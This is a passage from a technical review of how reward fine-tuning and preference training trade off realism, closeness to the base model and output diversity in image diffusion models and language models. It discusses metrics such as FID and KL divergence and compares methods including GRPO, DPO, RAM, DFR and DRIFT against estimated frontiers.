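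No program can compute $U$ exactly, but it can be approximated. Theis cites a method for detecting out-of-place images that replaces the mixture with the size of the compressed PNG file, and it detects them much better than probability alone does. Theis also suggests that classifier-free guidance roughly approximates $U$. Guidance favours images that are more probable with the prompt than without it, and the distribution without a prompt is a mixture over all possible prompts. This interpretation, which Theis doesn't test, might help explain why guidance can improve realism as well as adherence to the prompt.

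Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, use such critics in compression theory. Their requirement, algorithmic realism, is that every critic that a computer can approximate from below gives the reconstructions scores that stay bounded as the data get longer. These critics can detect subtle faults. One checks the longest run of heads in a sequence of coin tosses, which tends to be too short when people invent the sequence. A weaker requirement, that each symbol appear with the right frequency, would accept 101010… as fair tosses.

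They prove that unless the critic inspects impractically large batches, meeting this requirement takes exactly as many bits as the rate-distortion-perception function gives for perfect naturalness. The encoder and decoder also need no randomness. If the batches are so large that they reveal the whole distribution, the requirement is equivalent to matching that distribution, and shared random numbers become useful again.

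Fair coin tosses show the difference. At half a bit per toss, the best code under algorithmic realism gets about 11% of the tosses wrong, the same as with no naturalness requirement. If the distribution of whole sequences must be exactly right and there are no shared random numbers, the error is about 19.6%, according to a formula from Salehkalaibar and colleagues. The first code produces less variety, though nobody could notice the loss. For 1,000 tosses, it can produce at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

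Judging single outputs doesn't always remove the conflict. It doesn't even reduce it for the page of dots in the section on compression, where one dot in ten is black, because one long page contains enough dots for a critic to check their frequencies without seeing a second page. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, point out that the theory treats data as long sequences of independent symbols, which images are not. It is therefore an open question in practice how much a single photograph reveals about the system that made it.

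Benchmarks that use a vision-language model as the judge have no memory in Theis's sense. *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, uses such a judge to rate images from 14 models on ten qualities, one at a time. Realism went together with showing the right objects, but it appeared to conflict with getting the relations between them right, following a requested style, and handling ambiguous prompts. In one example, a picture of a couple at sunset with the man on the correct side scored 0.25 for realism, while another with the couple the wrong way round scored 0.76.

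Some of these conflicts arise because the study defines realism as similarity to the real world, so a good cubist portrait loses realism by following the prompt. It might be perfectly natural compared with real cubist paintings. The study can also label two qualities as conflicting even when their rank correlation is as high as 0.7, which means that they usually rise together. Of the seven text-to-image models, DALL-E 3 scored highest on realism, relations and style. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted another model, Sana, to balance the qualities better, all ten of its scores rose, so Sana had not been at a limit where improving one quality required worsening another.

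### What FID hides

FID has the opposite weakness, because it describes a large set of images and can miss faults that are obvious in single pictures. In *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared three ImageNet models with a set of real photographs. They added a quality score from Q-Align, a network that rates images individually, and consider a difference of 0.1 on its scale noticeable.

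| Images | FID | Precision | Recall | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.60 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 2.35 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.15 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 2.32 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 2.30 |

How the generated images compare with real photographs depends on the metric. The best model is nearly as close to the reference as real photographs are when measured by FID, but all three models have clearly worse quality scores. The generated images have higher precision than real photographs, meaning they fall within the real range more often, but lower recall, meaning they cover less of that range.

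The averages also hide large differences between classes. DiT-XL/2's images of espresso makers had a quality score of 2.03 without guidance, compared with 2.77 for real photographs. A little guidance raised the score to 2.12, and strong guidance lowered it to 1.54. Shao and colleagues noticed that guidance made the model overproduce a blurry style that is rare in the training images. They steered the model away from its own worst outputs, which raised the score to 2.43. Across ImageNet, the method improved visible quality without worsening FID. The quality score can't replace FID, however, because a model that produced the same excellent image of an espresso maker every time would score higher than the real photographs.

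## How much realism do image models lose in reward fine-tuning, and how much is avoidable?

Reward fine-tuning can badly damage an image model's realism. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned SiT, one of the ImageNet models in the previous section, on a score that rates one picture at a time. By the time the score stopped rising, the FID against real photographs had worsened from 8.30 to 34.26, pictures of the same class looked alike, and some had strange rainbow patterns. Other experiments show that a good part of such losses is avoidable, because a better training method can often bring the same starting model to the same reward with more variety and less change. These experiments don't show how much loss would remain under the best possible method, because they compare methods with one another and not with a computed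 frontier.

### From scores to training updates

Many recent image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), are flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. A flow model's network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image moves. In pretraining, developers mix a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and train the network to predict $\epsilon-x_0$, the direction from the photograph to the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocities backward to $t=0$.

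In each round of fine-tuning, the model draws a group of pictures for each prompt and a program scores them. A picture's advantage $A$ is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four bakery signs are correct and score 1, and the fourth scores 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.58 and the other has −1.73. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest, is then

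$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_0)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $p_\theta(x_0)$ is the probability of the finished picture.

Nobody can compute that probability for a real image model. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the problem. Flow-GRPO and similar methods add random noise at every sampling step, so that each step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known probability, and then make the steps that led to good pictures more likely. Regression methods ignore the steps. They mix the finished picture with fresh noise and train the network to predict its velocity again, weighting the error by the advantage so that predictions move toward the picture if the advantage is positive and away from it if negative. The weighted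 prediction error is only a stand-in for the log-probability, but it makes training much faster. In the paper's tests, a regression method called RAM (reinforce adjoint matching) reached the same reward 44 to 57 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

### What the usual penalty limits

To keep the tuned model close to the base model, most methods add a penalty on the squared difference between their velocities,

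$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2 .$$

Users see pictures, though, not velocities. If the sampler adds noise at every step, and the penalty has the right weight at each time, it equals the KL divergence between the two models' whole sampling paths. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{pictures}) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths leading to the same picture})\right].$$

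The last term can't be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on how far the images have moved. Metzer and colleagues used the same kind of split to separate the part due to the guided images from the part due to the steps that produce them.

The divergence between sampling paths can be a very loose upper bound on the divergence between the pictures they produce. Suppose a sampler has two steps that each toss a fair coin, and the second coin alone decides which of two pictures comes out. After tuning, the second step copies the first step's result. Each picture still appears half the time, so the divergence between the pictures is zero, but the divergence between the paths is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A penalty on path divergence would therefore penalise a change that no user could detect.

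In theory, the best solution avoids this waste if the sampler adds enough noise to make the finished picture independent of the starting noise. That solution changes how often each picture appears but not the routes to it, so the last term is zero. In practice, training doesn't reach the best solution. Regression methods also apply the penalty to re-noised pictures, with weights chosen for convenience, so the bound is only approximate for them.

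### Same reward, less drift

We don't need to know the frontier to test whether a loss was avoidable. If a second method starts from the same base model and reaches the same reward with less drift (distance from the base model's pictures), the first method's extra drift was avoidable. If no known method does, the loss may be fundamental, or nobody may have found a better one yet.

Passaro and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on two tasks, lettering and GenEval. GenEval checks whether a picture shows the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, as in "a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant". They stopped each run when it first reached a given reward, then compared 64 pictures per prompt with 64 from the base model. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between the two sets, and diversity as the average difference between pictures according to DreamSim, a network trained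 to match human judgments of similarity. The following results are for a GenEval reward of 0.95, up from the base model's 0.63.

| Method | Drift (FID to base) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 0.109 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 0.155 |
| RAM, penalty weight 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| RAM, penalty weight 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| RAM, penalty weight 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| DFR with a distance term | 111 | 0.200 |
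| DFR with a DreamSim term | 115 | 0.218 |

(These FIDs aren't comparable with the 8.30 and 34.26 above. With only 64 pictures, even two sets from the same model would be well above zero, so percentage reductions in these figures probably understate the reductions in real drift.)

Raising RAM's penalty weight from 1 to 3 removes 20 points of drift at the same reward, so at least that much of the drift at weight 1 was avoidable. The improvement doesn't continue at a weight of 4, where RAM reached a reward of only 0.94.

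DFR, for distributional functional rewards, is the method that Passaro and colleagues propose. It keeps RAM's velocity penalty and adds a second reward to each picture, which depends on what else the model is producing. In the version with a distance term, the added reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}[\rho(x,x')]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\rho(x,y)],$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between pictures. A picture does well if it is far from the tuned model's other pictures and close to the base model's. In the bakery example, let the distance be 1 between a street and a wall and 0 between two pictures of the same kind. The tuned model shows a street 20% of the time and the base model 95% of the time. A street then earns 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and a wall earns 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75. The same correction works without anyone having to notice that the streets were disappearing.

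At the higher GenEval reward of 0.96, the only RAM setting that qualified had a drift of 120 and a diversity of 0.174. The three versions of DFR had drifts of 111 to 114, and their diversities of 0.193 to 0.225 were up to 29% higher than RAM's. On lettering, at a reward of 0.96, RAM had a drift of 219 with a weak penalty and 137 at its best. A version of DFR that uses the Fréchet distance itself had a drift of 121. That version's measured drift is partly the quantity it trained on, but the distance-term version, which uses no image-recognition network, reached 125.

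Passaro and colleagues tried several penalty weights, so a badly chosen weight can't explain the gain. The result shows an avoidable loss on Fréchet distance and diversity, but it doesn't show that RAM was off the KL frontier. The exponential tilt is the best possible system only when KL divergence measures the loss, and DFR by design targets a different distribution, the tilt for the original reward plus the added one. A RAM model exactly on the KL frontier could therefore still do worse than DFR on Fréchet distance or diversity.

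### When variety rises and closeness falls

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the GuidanceNFT developers) calls the loss of variety an inherent "curse" of reward fine-tuning. It argues in part that without a KL penalty, the best system produces only the highest-scoring picture, as Korbak and colleagues had already pointed out. But with any positive penalty, the best system reweights the base model's pictures toward higher scores, and its output may still be quite varied.

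They also attribute the problem to the algorithm, whose update uses only pictures that the current model generates. Once the model stops generating street scenes, the sample contains none for the penalty to act on, so nothing brings them back. A different algorithm might correct this, because the fault lies in training on the model's own samples.

The DRIFT method makes three changes. It adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training, rewards pictures for differing from others in their group, and trains on only the most similar half of the pictures it generates. Similar pictures tend to have similar scores, so this selection keeps outliers from dominating the update. In a test with 16 pictures per prompt, training on the eight most alike gave a reward of 0.73 and a diversity of 0.58, while training on all 16 gave 0.54 and 0.47. Both runs used the same base model,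 reward and number of generated pictures, so the additional loss of variety from training on all 16 was avoidable.

The paper's first theorem, that the reward for variety leaves the best policy unchanged, can't be right in general. Summed over the sampling steps, this reward equals a constant times the diversity of the finished picture. So with a large enough weight, a varied set of pictures would beat copies of a single picture that scores slightly higher, which is presumably why the change helps. Passaro and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the DreamSim term in DFR.

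Liu and colleagues compared DRIFT with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient method, with and without a KL penalty. They also tested Nabla-GFlowNet, which trains directly toward the base model's distribution reweighted to favour high-reward images. The reward here is PickScore, rescaled from 0 to 1, and FID measures the distance between the fine-tuned model's pictures and the base model's.

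| Base model | Method | Reward | Diversity | FID to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| | GRPO | 0.70 | 0.41 | 23.7 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.67 | 0.47 | 18.1 |
| | Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.89 | 0.46 | 19.0 |
| | DRIFT | 0.94 | 0.63 | 22.1 |
| SD3.5-M | None | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0 |
| | GRPO | 0.80 | 0.36 | 47.3 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.39 | 42.4 |
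| | Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 31.5 |
| | DRIFT | 0.94 | 0.46 | 36.3 |

If we treat each row as one trained model, plain GRPO lost more realism than it had to in both cases. On SD3.5-M, adding the KL penalty improved all three numbers, and DRIFT improved them further. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Nabla-GFlowNet beat plain GRPO on all three. The comparison with penalised GRPO is weaker than it looks, though, because Liu and colleagues tried only one penalty weight, 0.001, and a larger one might have done better.

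On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT had the highest reward and the most variety, but its pictures were farther from the base model's than penalised GRPO's were. Averaged over all the fine-tuning methods in the comparison, DRIFT's FID on this model was 3.65% worse with PickScore and 2.27% worse with a second preference score, HPSv2. On SD3.5-M, it was 5.32% better with PickScore and 8.82% better with HPSv2.

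A model's images can become more varied without becoming closer to the base model's, because a reward for being different doesn't specify in what way. CADS, which perturbs the prompt during sampling and involves no fine-tuning, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a diversity of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for the base model, yet its FID to the base model was 8.3. Something similar happened when Passaro and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on lettering and tested it on general prompts. DFR with the DreamSim term had a diversity of 0.281, compared with 0.274 for the base model, and drifted slightly more than RAM at its best. If naturalness means closeness to the base model, then images more varied than the base model's are also less natural.

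### Correct lettering without the scene

Something similar to the bakery example happened with SD3.5-M. When Liu and colleagues, who developed GuidanceNFT, tuned the model on lettering with DiffusionNFT, the reward reached 0.971, but the pictures mostly showed the requested words and little else. Success on GenEval prompts, which weren't part of the training, fell to 3.5%. With GuidanceNFT, the lettering reward was slightly higher, at 0.975, and the model succeeded on 48.8% of GenEval prompts. The four published lettering examples from GuidanceNFT include a watch still on a wrist and a sign still on a mountain summit.

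Most of NFT's loss on GenEval was therefore avoidable, although guidance accounts for part of the difference between the two methods. The NFT model ran without guidance, and the base model succeeds 28.3% of the time without guidance and 63.6% with it. Compared with the base model under the same guidance setting, NFT lost about 25 percentage points and GuidanceNFT about 15.

Even the 15-point loss is avoidable. GenEval prompts don't ask for lettering, so a developer could send them to the base model and use the tuned model only when a prompt asks for words. This crude combination would keep the tuned model's 0.975 on lettering and the base model's 63.6% on GenEval. The loss occurs because one network handles both kinds of prompt, and training it on one kind changes its output for the other.

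Guidance and reward fine-tuning are hard to combine. Adding guidance to the finished NFT model cut its lettering reward from 0.971 to 0.192. When Liu and colleagues used guidance during training too, with standard NFT on GenEval, the model collapsed. They traced the problem to how NFT computes its updates.

In its simplest form, NFT trains the new velocity $v_\theta$ to match the velocities of high-scoring pictures. It also trains the mirror image of $v_\theta$, reflected through the old velocity, to match those of low-scoring pictures, which pushes $v_\theta$ itself away from them. For the two parts to work together, the centre of the reflection has to be the average velocity over all the sampled pictures that could lie behind a given noisy image. At that noisy image, let $\alpha$ be the average reward weight, between 0 and 1, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average velocities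 of high- and low-scoring pictures, and let $e$ be the error in the centre. The update that minimises NFT's loss is

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta + (1-2\alpha)\,e .$$

The first term is the intended improvement, and the second is unrelated to the reward. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is 1, the intended change is 0.32. If $e$ is −1, the error adds −0.6, so the update moves 0.28 in the wrong direction.

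The old velocity is roughly the right centre without guidance but not with it, because guided sampling doesn't retrace the path of pictures gradually gaining and losing noise (see the section on guidance). The mismatch occurs even with perfect networks. In an exact one-dimensional example, a quarter of the way from noise to data, the guided velocity is −1.91 times the current value, while the correct centre is −1.19 times it.

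GuidanceNFT estimates the centre instead of assuming it. A second network learns the average velocity from the guided pictures, and training uses its prediction as the centre. Developers discard this network afterwards, so it doesn't slow down sampling. In the GenEval experiment, the model trained with the estimated centre kept improving. Uncorrected NFT collapsed, and a version that used the guided velocity as its centre collapsed sooner. Versions with a larger measured error in the centre collapsed faster, which is good evidence for the explanation.

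The correction doesn't prevent every side effect. When Liu and colleagues trained on a mixture of three preference scores, GuidanceNFT got the highest training reward (1.528, against 1.519 for NFT) but had a lower GenEval success rate than NFT (63.0% against 67.1%).

### Rewarding the whole distribution

The loss can disappear if the reward measures naturalness. Li and colleagues, whose picture-by-picture reward drove SiT's FID to 34.26, also tuned the model with FID as the reward. A single picture has no FID, so they kept a set of 5,000 generated images, replaced 50 of them with new ones of the same classes, and calculated the FID of the updated set. Each of the 50 new images received the negative of that FID as its reward.

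After 450 training steps, SiT's FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. A similar distance based on DINOv2 features, which the reward didn't use, fell from 230 to 165, so the improvement wasn't just an artifact of the Inception network.

This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make an image model less realistic. It doesn't show that the rise to 34.26 was avoidable, because the two runs pursued different rewards, and Li and colleagues don't report that the model tuned on FID also reached the other model's preference score. Realism is measured here against real photographs, so SiT had to move away from its original output to improve, and a strong penalty for leaving the base model would have held it back.

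Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for weather in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*. They tuned a faster version of GenCast, a diffusion model that produces many possible forecasts. The reward was a score that is best when the forecasts have the same distribution as the actual weather, so accuracy and naturalness are nearly the same goal. The tuned model needed 8 steps instead of 59 and beat the original on 93% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast length that they tested. Without the reward, the best fast version beat the original on 75%.

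### A front of tested methods is not a limit

Most rewards aren't like that, and for those Jacq and colleagues plotted Pareto fronts of FID against reward. They tuned ImageNet models on four rewards: two simple pixel scores, the Inception Score, and an image-text network's score for how well a picture matches the word "red". They ran each method at many strengths, measured FID and reward on 50,000 pictures at intervals during training, and kept only the results that no other result from the same method beat on both measures.

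Their own method, rewarded moment matching distillation (RMMD), first trains a model that needs only a few sampling steps. It then raises the reward while penalising differences between the average clean image the tuned model produces from a noisy one and the average the original model would produce. If the penalty instead compared individual predictions that involve chance, the model could reduce it by varying less, because the expected squared difference between two random predictions is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means.

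RMMD achieved a better tradeoff between reward and realism than its main rivals, DRaFT and HyperNoise, on every reward compared and at both image sizes. So at some reward levels, the extra realism lost by DRaFT and HyperNoise was avoidable. With the "red" reward, one version of DRaFT turned whole pictures red, and another left the bird in the picture alone but added red shadows. Some of the rise in FID isn't a defect, because ordinary photographs aren't especially red, and reward-tilted FID would allow for that. RMMD also outperformed DI++, a method that generates pictures in one step, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning method because the one-step model began with an FID of 2.65 and the eight-step model with 1.26.

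An empirical front like this shows the best tradeoffs found so far, and better ones may be possible. Before RMMD, the best results of DRaFT and HyperNoise would have formed the front for these rewards and looked just as much like a limit. Jacq and colleagues also improved DRaFT's results by adding a penalty to it. RMMD never improved FID during reward tuning, which may reflect a real conflict between reward and realism, a weakness of the method, or a starting model that was already very good.

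None of the image experiments described here compares its models with a computed frontier. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares a tuned model with the exact optimum, but for points in a plane rather than images. The points come from a mixture of normal distributions and the reward is linear, so the exponential tilt has a simple formula. Under this tilt, each cluster keeps its shape, moves toward higher reward, and becomes more or less common.

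The identity that proves the tilt optimal can also be used to check how close an image model is to the optimum, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) applies the identity to diffusion models. When the KL penalty has a weight of 1, a model's penalised reward is below the maximum, $\log \mathbb{E}_p[e^r]$, by exactly the model's KL divergence from the tilt. Developers can estimate this maximum by scoring pictures from the base model. The penalised reward includes the tuned model's divergence from the base model, which developers can't compute, but they can substitute the divergence between the two models' sampling paths. The path divergence is never smaller, so the result would be an upper bound on the tuned model's distance from the optimum. A small value would show that the model was close to the optimum, but a large one might only mean that the bound was loose.

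A rougher calculation for GenEval suggests that a model might score much higher while staying close to its base model. The base SD3.5-M scores 0.63. If it passed 63% of the time on every prompt, and each picture simply passed or failed, discarding most of the failures would raise the pass rate to 95% with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.29 nats. An ideal judge who saw one picture could tell whether it came from the filtered set or the base model 66% of the time. The true minimum divergence is probably higher, because the base model must fail some prompts much more often than others. Tuning to 0.95 reduced diversity by 28% to 69%, depending on the method. Measuring the diversity of the filtered pictures would show how much of that reduction comes from getting the objects right.

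## How far from the limit are fine-tuned language models?

When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared fine-tuned language models with the computed frontier, the three standard training methods achieved only about half to three quarters of the possible gain in reward, while best-of-n achieved nearly all of it. The training methods therefore changed the models more than their gains in reward required. But this comparison measures distance from models already trained to imitate example responses, and other studies find that language models often lose most of their variety during that earlier training.

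### Three training methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scores responses with a reward model, as is usual, but adds another network, the critic, to predict each score. Training makes responses more likely when they score higher than predicted. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model. The critic takes extra memory and can be inaccurate on long texts, according to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025).

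GRPO, which is also used to tune image models, has no critic. It compares each response's score with the average score for a group of responses to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. It uses no reward model or fresh responses. With a KL penalty, the target of all three methods is an exponential tilt of the starting model, but DPO's reward is only implicit in the ranked pairs.

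### Distance from the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they tuned Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to give safe answers to BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to elicit harmful ones. In the second, they tuned the smaller Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. They estimated each frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, tried 13 to 18 settings for each training method on each task, and ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000. These are the highest gains in reward within the range of the estimated frontier, which ends at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summaries:

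| Method | Gain, safety | Share of limit | Gain, summaries | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

(PPO's two best summary runs were so noisy that the main comparison leaves them out. The best of the others gained 0.187, or 48% of the limit.)

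The percentages are only a rough guide because each method may have reached its highest gain at a different distance from the starting model. But all three training methods were well below the frontier at every distance tested. PPO and GRPO gave broadly similar curves across five random seeds, so the shortfall wasn't due to an unlucky run. It is less clear which of the two is better, since GRPO reached the higher maximum on both tasks but PPO had the larger area under its curve for every seed.

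Best-of-n matches the estimated limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. At the far end of the frontier, the estimate gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring of the 10,000 responses, which is also the response that best-of-10,000 returns. The two would agree there even if the true limit were much higher. Closer to the starting model, many responses share the weight, so the agreement is better evidence that best-of-n is near the true limit. The training methods fall short either way, because if the estimated limit is too low, they are even further from the true one.

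Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the cause may be too few responses per prompt during training or a badly calibrated reward. They cite work that closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n by calibrating the reward. Their own results give little support to the first explanation. On the safety task, increasing the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64, with the other listed settings unchanged, raised GRPO's gain only from 2.066 to 2.083. On summaries, going from 8 to 16 lowered the gain slightly, from 0.276 to 0.273.

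The comparison also puts trained networks at a disadvantage. Best-of-n chooses among finished responses after scoring them, whereas a tuned model has to make good responses likely while generating them one token at a time. The frontier allows any distribution over responses, including some that a network of this size may be unable to produce. DPO is at a further disadvantage because it is trained without access to the reward that the test measures.

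These percentages may not hold for current systems, since both models are small and old. Best-of-n's result also took a lot of compute, with almost 10,000 responses per prompt near the far end of the frontier.

### Does reinforcement learning stay closer than imitation?

Reinforcement learning looks better when compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier abilities. The researchers also compared KL divergence on the chemistry task, and found that the GRPO models had moved less from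 the starting model.

They studied the reason in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where any digit of the same parity counts as correct. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network answers 4 with probability 40%, 0 with probability 10%, and an odd digit otherwise. Discarding the odd answers gives perfect accuracy at a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Training on examples that label every even digit 0 also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first solution because it reweights answers the network already gives, while SFT fits whatever answers are in the examples.

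Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with a yes-or-no reward, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that if the model can represent two distributions, it can also represent any mixture of them, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

Further experiments support this explanation. On the chemistry task, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which learned from good and bad answers written in advance, behaved like SFT. The source of the answers mattered more than whether training included bad ones. In the digit task, SFT outperformed reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original answers.

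Training a model on its own outputs doesn't always keep it close to the original model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model writes its own responses but learns to match a copy of itself that has extra information. The paper proves that this generally moves the model further than necessary for its gain in success. Distance also doesn't fully predict how much a model forgets. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two tuned models had drifted almost equally far from the base model, by a different measure of distance, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

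These results are compatible with GRPO falling far short of the frontier. Shenfeld and colleagues show that GRPO stays closer to the starting model than SFT does, but it could still move much further than necessary.

### What tuning does to variety

A small KL divergence from the starting model doesn't show that a fine-tuned model's text resembles human writing, especially if the starting model has already lost some of its variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this loss. In three stories a tuned model wrote when asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye", a woman named Elara vanished and "Her side of the bed was cold".

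Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) traced the loss of diversity through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

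| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and trained on responses from more sources, which brought back some of the lost variety. RL-Zero, which was trained without imitation, kept nearly all of the base model's variety but met only 49% of the requirements in IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. Think met 79%. RL-Zero therefore doesn't show that a model can follow instructions as well as Think does without losing variety.

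Fine-tuning reduced the variety of the stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, while those of the final Think and Instruct models were equivalent to about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This loss of variety is easy to miss if one looks only at wording. Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

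Sometimes the loss of variety is a failure to follow the instruction. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when asked to pick evenly among several options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. A model that chose evenly would follow the instruction better and produce more varied output, so a tradeoff between the two doesn't explain this behaviour.

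Comparisons with people are rarer, and they often lack a base model. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) had language models answer a survey of musical taste in place of real respondents. The models overstated the popularity of 10 to 14 of the 17 genres, depending on the developer. The largest error was 64 percentage points, for folk music. Without results from the base models, we can't tell how much of this overstatement came from tuning.

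Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked by a persuader to donate to a charity, and compared the results with 200 real conversations. With ordinary prompts, the distribution of the models' donations was quite different from people's. Asking a model for several possible replies with their probabilities, and then choosing among them, brought the donations closer to people's. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the human conversations, though its language was still more complex than people's.

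### Is the loss the price of better answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes inevitably loses some variety, because wrong answers are varied too. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. If tuning had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before.

| Task | Share of the lost variety that remained among correct answers |
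|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |

By this measure, removing mistakes accounts for nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but only about a sixth on IFEval. With a yes-or-no reward, the exponential tilt keeps correct answers in their original proportions to one another, so better compliance doesn't require the other five sixths of the loss on IFEval.

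With a graded reward, however, even the best possible algorithm can narrow the range of good answers. Suppose two answers are equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the tilt makes the higher-reward one about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. Their remedy is to change the rewards so that the best solution includes many good answers. Developers can avoid this kind of loss if they are indifferent between the two answers, but not if they want the highest average reward.

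### Do people prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues blame the people who rate responses. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same correctness score in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated weight on log-probability was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

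To see how such a preference reduces variety, add a term $\alpha\log p(y)$ to the true reward. The exponential tilt then becomes

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the base model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so any algorithm that optimises this reward raises the share of the most common joke from 50% to 97%.

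But the size of the effect in this calculation is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the estimate refers to the average per token, a response of 100 tokens has an effective α of 0.0057. Then γ is about 1.06, the most common joke's share rises from 50% to 51%, and a collapse would require a much smaller λ.

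The ratings may also reflect quality. Responses matched for correctness can still differ in clarity and coherence, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective. The paper also found that later training made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. If the model had absorbed the raters' taste, one might expect its judgments to shift too.

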